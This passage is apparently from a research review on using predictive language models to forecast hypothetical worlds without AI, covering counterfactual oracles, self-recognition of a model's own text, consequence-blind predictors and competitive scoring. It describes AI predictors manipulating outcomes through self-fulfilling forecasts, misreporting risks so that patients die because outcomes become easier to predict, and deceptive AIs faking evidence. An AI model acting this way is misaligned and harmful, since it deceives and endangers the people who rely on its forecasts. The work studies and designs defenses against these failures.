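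### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a system, the counterfactual oracle, that has no reason to consider its influence. It answers questions about some quantity F, such as a company's profit. Occasionally, and at random, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero before they read what it wrote. Its reward for an answer o is therefore

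R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². Because only erased answers earn anything, the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given an erasure. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so the answer cannot change F.

In a small experiment, they trained a simple neural network this way on 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for public ones, because it kept predicting what each company would have earned if nobody had seen the forecast.

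Heitzig objects that this answers the wrong question, because anyone who has read the answer knows that the assumption "nobody reads this" is false. The oracle would forecast a profit of 6 for a company that goes on to earn 7.8. Heitzig would instead have the predictor report a set of values determined by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice about what to report. For the toy company, the rule would give roughly the interval from 6, the profit without a forecast, to 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast.

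This objection is serious for an investor but much less so for the health institute, which does not need to know what will really happen by 2050. A treatment that doctors would have discovered in another world may well work in this one. Rubi and Johannes similarly say that a world without AI could still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying AI deployment.

Hubinger and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, which they can condition but cannot easily train with erasures. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so if the prompt simply describes a world where they do, the model's forecast might include a strange cause, such as an AI having already taken over. The researchers instead suggest describing a world where people committed in advance to let a true random number generator, such as a quantum one, decide whether they would look at the output.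 The prompt then reports that the generator produced the number for "ignore". This result is unlikely, but it needs no explanation beyond chance. If the real users make the same commitment, the described world also looks much like the real one.

However, the users can only show the model a report of the draw. The model may assign some probability to a deceptive AI having tampered with the generator or tricked people into trusting a fake one. A lucky draw might also make the people in the predicted world suspect that they are in a simulation, since anyone who set one up to get an unread forecast would make sure that the draw came out this way.

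*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids real erasures by making them only in the world model that the system uses for planning. This requires a world model that designers can edit separately, and it isn't obvious that a language model has one.

### What ignoring the output leaves in place

Even if nobody reads a model's forecast, other predictors may predict it, and people may read their forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a simple version of this problem. If operators ask a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased, the first oracle may predict this, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore tell operators not to ask the question again.

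That rule does not help when the other oracle belongs to someone else. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will see it but people will see the other's. The toy company shows what could happen if investors respond to both oracles in the same way. One oracle first forecasts 6. Investors will read that forecast, so the other oracle forecasts 7.8. The first then revises its forecast to 8.88, and the second revises its own to 9.53. The forecasts approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling value that the design was supposed to avoid.

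Describing a world in which the model does not exist has a similar weakness. People there would still want an answer, and they might build another predictor to get one. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the hypothetical world must be one where nobody can build any oracle, but they don't know how to train a model to predict such a world. An erasure can occur at random in the real world and provide training data, but no real data come from a world where oracles are impossible. What counts as an oracle is also unclear, since people can cause an asset bubble without any machine.

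Another reason Hubinger and colleagues wanted a world with no powerful AI at all is that models trained in similar ways tend to make similar predictions. Suppose the model does not exist in the described world but some of its close relatives do. It could infer that they will probably make the same forecast it does, then look for a forecast that would come true if they all made it. It could do this without recognizing any text or treating itself as part of that world. Blandfort and Pawar's tests suggest that similar models do make similar predictions.

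The model may also reason from the fact that it exists. Users could ask only about a period before anyone built the model, so that its forecast cannot affect the events it describes. But the model still knows that it was eventually built, and Hubinger and colleagues note that it could draw on details such as its size, architecture and amount of training data. It might then skew every forecast toward a history in which it gets built. In the institute's review, for example, chip factories might keep getting rebuilt despite the foreword.

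A model could assign very low probability to a world without AI because it has learned that it is an AI, even if it did not recognize any of the review as its own writing. Hiding who wrote the review would therefore not solve that problem.

### A report too good for people to have written

The content of a report can also undermine the hypothesis, whoever wrote it. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. The foreword leaves a probability of 1 in 1,000 that an AI wrote the report. The report describes a complete cure for resistant infections, discovered within a year. In such a situation, people would write a report like this once in 100,000 cases, and an AI would write one once in 10. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an AI author is

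(0.001 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.91

The model initially assigns almost all the probability to people writing the text, but ends up assigning 91% to an AI writing it. The table shows how this result depends on the foreword and on how ambitious the report is. It assumes throughout that an AI would write the report in 1 of 10 cases.

| Chance of an AI author before the report | How often people would write it | Chance of an AI author after the report |
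|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Once in 100,000 cases | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Once in 100,000 cases | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Once in 1,000 cases | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Once in 100 cases | 1% |

Making an AI author 100 times less likely beforehand helps exactly as much as asking for something that people would write 100 times more often. Asking for less is probably more reliable, because Hubinger and colleagues argue that a foreword can only do so much. The model may give some probability to a powerful AI that already exists and can fake any evidence. Suppose that probability and the probability of the events in the foreword are both 1 in 1,000. If such an AI knew which foreword the institute would use, it could arrange for that foreword to appear. The two explanations would then be about equally likely, so the foreword would raise the probability of a powerful AI from 0.1% to about 50%.

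The argument assumes that such an AI would want the institute to see this particular foreword. The model could also find a more ordinary explanation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might take unusually good research as a sign that the described world is more advanced in that field, which would make human authorship much less surprising.

A coherent predictor sampling at temperature 1 would write a report this good in only about one run in 9,100, and the probabilities it assigns to possible authors would, on average across runs, stay the same. The 91% becomes a problem when something other than ordinary sampling puts the report on the page. For example, the institute might announce the cure on the title page, or generate thousands of reviews and continue the most impressive one.

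It might also start each run with the results of the previous one, hoping to get decades of research in stages. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this, because a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than after a year. Four successive reports, each ten times as likely to come from an AI as from people, would together be as strong a sign of AI authorship as the miracle cure. They add that the model would eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictor like itself had done the research.

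### A predictor with no concept of itself

Many of these problems would disappear if the predictor never reasoned about itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes a system whose model of the world does not treat the system itself as special. That model could include news of an AI project running on a supercomputer in Mexico without identifying the project as the system itself. To find a cure for cancer, users would ask the system for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one.

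Byrnes pointed out that if newspapers had reported the cure, the system might answer the next question by predicting that scientists would ask the oracle in Mexico for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. He therefore suggested asking only about discoveries by people who have no access to an AI oracle.

A reader objected that nobody knows how to build such a system. If a system affects the world, knowing this helps it predict the world, so a good predictor would probably learn it. Byrnes gave up the requirement a few weeks later in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. He called it unnecessary and suspected that it would make the predictor worse, since it is useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. But he kept the hypothetical questions, such as how someone might design a better solar cell in a world without human-level AI. He expected the answers to be practical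 and close to what people want, because the predicted inventors would be human.

Byrnes also worried about systems whose outputs determine what they read next. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a system names a promising material for solar cells and then has to predict journal articles about it. If articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and those about hematite are clear, the system might name hematite because the text that follows will be easier to predict. A reader replied that a system sampling from a consistent probability distribution would not make this mistake in reasoning, because the probability of "pyrite" should not depend on how confusing any particular article about pyrite is. Byrnes accepted the logic but doubted that practical systems would always be consistent. The experiments on drifting beliefs by Falck and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues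 give his doubt some support.

By 2021, Byrnes thought "self-awareness" had been the wrong term. He asked instead whether a system performs a computation because of the effects it expects that computation to have on the outside world. A system could receive its own internal activations as extra data and learn to predict them, at least roughly, without adjusting them to make later ones more predictable. It would then have a model of itself but not use it to influence anything. He was only slightly hopeful that training on past data would produce such systems. One critic replied that training could produce a system that acts on its effects because such a system is simpler, even if nothing rewards it for doing so. Byrnes had also lost interest in pure predictors by then, because he expected human-level AI to need reinforcement learning.

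Bengio and colleagues defend a related position. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers as facts about the world, but it does not favor an answer because of those effects. To achieve this, they would never let the consequences of a deployed answer influence training.

### Answering the question as posed

If a model can think about itself without acting on those thoughts, it can also know that it wrote every paragraph of the review and still answer the institute's question. A person can say what doctors would have done after the earthquakes without believing that the earthquakes happened. Hubinger and colleagues make this point in a footnote. They write that asking about a hypothetical world without other AI systems should work whether or not the model believes it is in that world, whereas a model that avoids influencing events by predicting the past has to know that it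 is not in the past.

This is a strong reply to the worry about self-recognition. It means "I wrote this" need not count as evidence against the foreword, just as a novelist knowing that she wrote one chapter is not evidence about what happens in the next. The 91% calculation would no longer apply either, because it compares explanations for a report that appeared in the world, whereas the institute has stipulated which explanation is true.

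Rubi and Johannes describe two kinds of predictor for hypothetical worlds. The first has an accurate picture of the real world, including its own existence, and uses it to answer questions about a different world. The second has a false picture, in which nobody will see its predictions. They expect the first to be much easier to build, because removing specific knowledge from a model is hard and may make it less capable. They would still prefer a model that has no knowledge of itself, since it would be less likely to manipulate anyone. Another concern is that nobody can check a forecast about a world that does not exist, so training may favor hypothetical worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones.

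The reply depends on the model treating the foreword as a stipulation, but a base model has no separate channel for stipulations and can only treat the foreword as an observation. Bengio and colleagues would change this by training their predictor to distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x". A question could then assume that no advanced AI exists, without any document to support it. They specify what converting ordinary text into this form must achieve, but they do not provide an algorithm for it.

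A post-trained assistant can at least receive an instruction such as "assume that this is true, and do not question it". It might follow that instruction for a paragraph but gradually abandon it over fifty pages.

Even an explicit stipulation has to be consistent with everything to which the model assigns probability one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observes that a hypothetical scenario need not match reality, but that if it flatly contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. Suppose a model assigns zero probability to a world where AI development stopped in the 2020s, because its training data describe AI systems from later years. It would have no basis for predicting what doctors in that world discovered. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but their answers about nearly impossible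 worlds may still be unreliable.

### What experiments say so far

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model's forecast of a hypothetical world changes when the model recognizes its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how confident models were, but not whether they remained faithful to a hypothesis.

One of their control experiments suggests that more than certainty changes. They gave the same post-trained model conversations in the same chat format, with the assistant's turns written either by the model itself or by a small Qwen model. The directions that represented surprise and entropy in the model's activations were almost unrelated between the two cases, so chat formatting cannot be the only reason these representations change. But the small model's answers probably also differed in style and quality, and a change in how a model represents its own uncertainty need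 not affect what it predicts about antibiotics.

Evidence on other hypothetical questions is less encouraging. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation. Its remedy is to let a model call itself through its API with a controlled prompt, so that it observes the decision instead of imagining it. The institute's model faces a similar task if it has to write as though it did not know who wrote the earlier pages. The remedy would be hard to apply there, because the model cannot continue the review without reading those pages. But the finding concerns models' own decisions, and a model might still be good at imagining doctors in another world.

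A fairly simple experiment could test directly for self-recognition. An experimenter could write one foreword and follow it with three pages by the model, another model or a doctor, all equally good and equally predictable to the model. The experimenter would then measure the probabilities the model gives to two fixed continuations, one in which microbiologists designed the next drug trial and one in which an AI system did. If the AI version gained probability only after the model's own pages, self-recognition would be the likely cause. If it gained as much after the other model's pages, the model would probably be reacting to AI prose in general. The test would also need to be repeated with a foreword that does not mention AI, since a model might mention AI in any long review about the future of medicine.

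## Can a predictor be kept from acting on self-recognition?

If such a test found that a model's own pages shift its forecast toward AI, the institute could try to keep the model from noticing that it wrote them, or look for a model that notices but doesn't change its forecast. Hubinger and colleagues describe the second goal as having the model learn to predict what would follow the text if it had appeared on the internet, regardless of what produced it. They want to avoid the model learning that, because it wrote the text, the continuation is whatever it would say next.

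They doubt that anyone can hide authorship reliably, because so many things are easier to check than to produce. For the similar problem of a model recognizing a prompt, they consider leaving every checkable detail out of the text. But it would be hard to be sure that none remained, and the omissions could themselves be a clue.

They are uncertain about the other goal. Pretraining data contain almost none of the model's own text, so both rules fit the data equally well. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendency of a training method to favor some solutions over others.

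### Removing AI text from the training data

A developer could remove all AI-written text from the training data and keep all human-written text, including text about AI. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would learn that AI exists but that the text it predicts is never AI-written. It might then treat its own paragraphs as human-written.

However, if the filter misses some AI text, the rule of predicting only human authors no longer fits the data. Nobody knows how to control what a model infers about how its data were collected. Hubinger and colleagues add that a powerful AI could steer what people write, so even predicting only human authors might not keep out its influence.

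Jacob Pfau, a reader of the forum version, pointed out another difficulty. The more strictly developers clean the data, the more a model gains from understanding how they did it, which is a step toward understanding its own situation. Hubinger and colleagues agreed that such understanding is useful in pretraining, though less so than in reinforcement learning. They also recommend collecting data as simply as possible, so that the correct account of where the data come from is easy to learn, but an elaborate filter makes that account more complicated.

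A base model may not need AI text filtered out of its pretraining data. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B was presumably trained on some AI text from the web, and its entropy was still about the same on its own text as on other text. For a post-trained model, the filter may not be enough, because post-training often reintroduces AI text.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Training a model only on old text is a surer way to exclude AI writing than telling a current model to act as though its knowledge ended earlier. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such an instruction does not reliably remove what the model learned later.

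Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Luo and colleagues compared the base versions of both models with two modern ones on multiple-choice tests where guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easy school science | Continuing an everyday scene |
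|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the historical models, because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable everyday scenes in period prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which still left a large gap. Poor scans also handicap the historical models. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Newer AI transcribers are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

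Both models reproduce some information from after their cutoffs. talkie gives some details of World War II and the founding of the United Nations. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a long-running serial that the library had dated by its first volume. Such leaks seem rare. When asked about 1,168 events after its cutoff, one post-trained version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 0.1%. But it did so for only 6.2% of events before the cutoff, so the low figure partly reflects poor recall overall.

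Post-training is a more serious leak for the institute's purpose. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers during preference training, then trained talkie on conversations it had held with Claude Opus 4.6. This process left an earlier version "speaking in listicles". Luo and colleagues were stricter and limited answers to words from a historical source passage plus a short list of function words.

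A model that knows nothing about AI could therefore still have picked up an AI's style. It could also have learned to treat its own text differently, since preference training contributed to the entropy gap in OLMo-3. No one seems to have checked a historical model for this.

A model with a 1913 cutoff also couldn't write about the institute's subject, because its training text doesn't cover antibiotics. A later cutoff would help. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces historical models of Polish, lists ChronoGPT, a series with one version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. The 2019 version's training text could cover antibiotic resistance and would include very little AI prose. But the largest models of this kind that Luo and colleagues mention have only 4 billion parameters. Earlier research reviewed in *Wieszcz-XIX* also found that language models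 get worse on text from after their training period and that greater size alone doesn't fix this, and a review dated 2050 would be 31 years past the cutoff.

### Labeling the source

Developers could label every training document with its date and web address. The institute would then put a medical journal's address at the top of its review. Hubinger and colleagues think such labels would help, but a model that has learned that people can invent labels may discount them. They suggest that developers commit to training only on genuine labels. The institute's label would still be false, so this works only if the model continues the review as if it were a training document.

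The experiments on the Assistant label and on swapped author names suggest that labels can have a strong effect. But about half of the models that Li and colleagues tested had no distinct activations for the Assistant's turn, so a model may need training before it relies on a label. A label at the top of a review would also have to outweigh fifty pages of evidence about who was writing.

### Rewriting the text to hide its author

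Someone could rephrase each paragraph before the model continues the text. The lightest version is the synonym replacement that Mahbub and Feng tested on models judging pairs of answers. It takes little compute and doesn't seem to hurt quality. Thirty people made 2,500 comparisons between original and altered answers and showed no detectable preference. But it hardly affected recognition in four additional models. GPT-OSS 20B picked out its own answer 72.9% of the time after the change, down from 76.2%, and Kimi-K2 went from 67.0% to 65.9%.

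Changing the style of code made Llama-3.1-70B worse at distinguishing its own programs from those of GPT-3.5 (from 42.9% to 32.4%), but better at distinguishing them from those of a small Mistral model (from 33.3% to 55.6%).

Heavier rewriting may not be enough, because models have been found to rely on whether they agree with the answers when style no longer distinguishes them. The review would still contain the model's opinions about antibiotics even if a person rephrased it. If another AI rephrased it, the page might no longer look like the model's own work but would probably still look like an AI's. A rephrased paragraph in the Assistant's turn is also a prefill, and Claude Opus 4.5 became more likely to notice inserted text after another model had rephrased it. Rephrasing the text to hide who wrote it could therefore reveal that it had been edited.

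Developers could instead edit the model's activations. Subtracting the authorship vector made the Llama-3-8B chat model answer "no" whenever it was asked if it had written a text, but the same edit may not change how the model continues a text.

### Temperature 1 and short separate runs

Sampling at temperature 1 keeps a coherent predictor's belief that the author is an AI from rising on average as it reads its own words, but it doesn't hide anything. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B has flat entropy at temperature 1, which is consistent with this but doesn't guarantee a steady belief about the author. For a post-trained model in the chat format, even entropy doesn't stay steady at temperature 1. The institute would also have to accept whatever the model wrote, because choosing the best of several drafts changes the distribution again.

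The institute could also replace the long document with many short runs. Each run would start from the same 300-word foreword and produce one 150-word paragraph on a different question, so the model's own words would never make up more than a third of the page. But no paragraph could build on another, so this works only for research that people can divide up in advance. Pasting the results into the next foreword would bring back the original problem.

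The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance that the model continues the text as an AI would, the chance of this happening at least once is 9.5% after 100 runs and 63% after 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case in which the risk would not grow this way. If the model already has the information to determine whether deceptive AIs are likely, and only its users are unsure, the runs will either all be affected or all be safe, however many there are. They also consider comparing similar runs and taking the majority answer, which helps only if a single bad output can't do serious damage.

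### Is a base model enough?

The measurements suggest that using a base model is a simpler remedy. Asvin G. and Lindsey found no entropy gap in base models, as one would expect if these models either don't recognize their own text or recognize it but don't use that information. There is a hint of the second possibility in Llama-3-8B, whose base version represents a difference between model-written and human text but doesn't use it when asked who wrote a text.

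This result is not enough to rely on by itself. Predictions can differ even when their entropy is equal, and the texts were short answers to everyday questions. The gap in post-trained models grew with model size, and base models might develop one only at much larger sizes than these experiments tested.

A base model is also harder to use. It isn't trained to follow instructions, so the institute would have to steer it entirely through the document. Hubinger and colleagues found it harder to get a serious attempt at a research problem from davinci than from related post-trained models, and presenting the text as a technical report from a real research group did not seem to help.

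The institute might compromise by using a model from partway through post-training and having it write the review as plain text. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-3 32B had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text only in the Assistant's turn. In the user's turn and in plain text, its entropy was higher on its own text. Preference training then made its entropy lower on its own text in all three formats, and reinforcement learning modestly widened that gap. The fine-tuned version would therefore avoid the usual gap in plain text, but its predictions may still depend on who wrote the page, since its entropy differs between its own text and other models' text.

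Giving the model another role would not solve the problem either. When Asvin G. and Lindsey told all five models in their comparison to write and read as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

### Getting a model to ignore authorship

Whether a text's authorship affects a model's predictions depends on what the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues contrast a predictor that has a fixed "camera" with a general inductor. The predictor with a fixed camera predicts what one particular process would record, such as what appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. It would continue a review as a page that this process had collected, even if it could detect that a program had generated the words. A general inductor considers every source that might have produced the text, including itself, so recognizing its own style could change its forecast.

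Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the general inductor is the simpler of the two, so training might favor it. They expect that finding out how a given model produces its predictions will require interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

Developers could try to train a model directly to ignore who wrote a text, perhaps by replacing the middle of a human article with the model's own version and training the model to predict the original ending. This is only a suggestion, and it could backfire. The model's version would often contradict the original ending, so the training might reward the model for recognizing its own text and discounting it.

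Keeping a predictor from acting on self-recognition would also have a drawback, because a model that treats its own words like any others will treat its guesses as evidence, as in the "Maxwell" example. If it guesses in the review's second paragraph that a drug passed its trials, it may recommend the drug in the tenth on that basis. The institute would have to check the medicine independently, however closely the model followed the foreword.

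### Ignoring consequences

A predictor that recognizes itself is more dangerous if it also chooses its words for their effects. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor consequence-blind if it chooses its predictions without regard to any effect they could have on the world. A counterfactual oracle need not be consequence-blind, since it could still word its answers to influence readers in the real world.

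They equate consequence-blindness with following what they call a lonely causal decision theory. Such a predictor ignores that similar systems will probably make the same prediction, and that its prediction will change what other agents do. It must also be myopic, meaning that it does not sacrifice the accuracy of one prediction to make later ones easier.

Rubi and Johannes know of no training method that makes such a predictor likely, but they think myopia may arise by default. They also think training may favor honest forecasts, because reporting a probability takes less computation than working out which report would score best, and the two procedures give the same result on past data.

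Even so, a consequence-blind predictor can be wrong about who wrote the page. It could attribute the foreword to an AI and predict what that AI would write next, even though the effect on readers plays no part in its predictions.

One of their suggestions would at least limit the damage from self-recognition. The predictor would replace its own forecasts, wherever they occur in the world it is predicting, with those of a simpler system. In the earlier formula p = σq + (1 − σ)r, this fixes the value of q, the predictor's estimate of what it would write. The equation then has only one solution even at σ = 1, where previously any output would have been correct. Small errors also stay small. If the simpler system writes A with probability 0.51 and other authors write it half the time, the predictor never gives A more than 0.51. In the earlier example, an error of the same size pushed the probability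 to 0.99. But a predictor that was sure it was reading itself would write what the simpler system would write, which is still not what the doctors would have written.

### Making predictors compete

Changing how developers score predictions can remove one reason for a predictor to influence events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of intensive-care patients who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A predictor states the risk under each option, and the doctors choose the option with the lower risk. Suppose the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest, the doctors provide extra care and its expected score is −0.50. If it falsely claims that extra care raises the risk above 90%, the doctors withhold the care, and its accurate forecast of 90% gives it an expected score of −0.33.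 The predictor scores better when more patients die because outcomes are easier to predict at a 90% risk than at a 20% risk.

Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. If two predictors are both honest, each has an expected score of zero whatever the doctors do, so neither gains by influencing their decision. Suppose instead that one predictor gives the risk with extra care as 95%, while the other honestly gives it as 20%. Under one of Hudson's rules, the doctors act on the more favorable forecast for each option, so they provide the care. The dishonest predictor's expected score is then −1.91, and the honest predictor's is +1.91.

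Hudson proves that with this rule the doctors choose the best option in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. The proof assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities. In simulations of a toy environment, training on these competitive scores improved the forecasts and the decisions, and could remove manipulation that the models had already learned.

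The institute could not score its review this way, because it can never observe an outcome from a world without AI. It could train predictors on real decisions and hope that they remain honest when predicting the review. But if a predictor classifies the foreword as AI-written, its honest forecast will still be of an AI's review.
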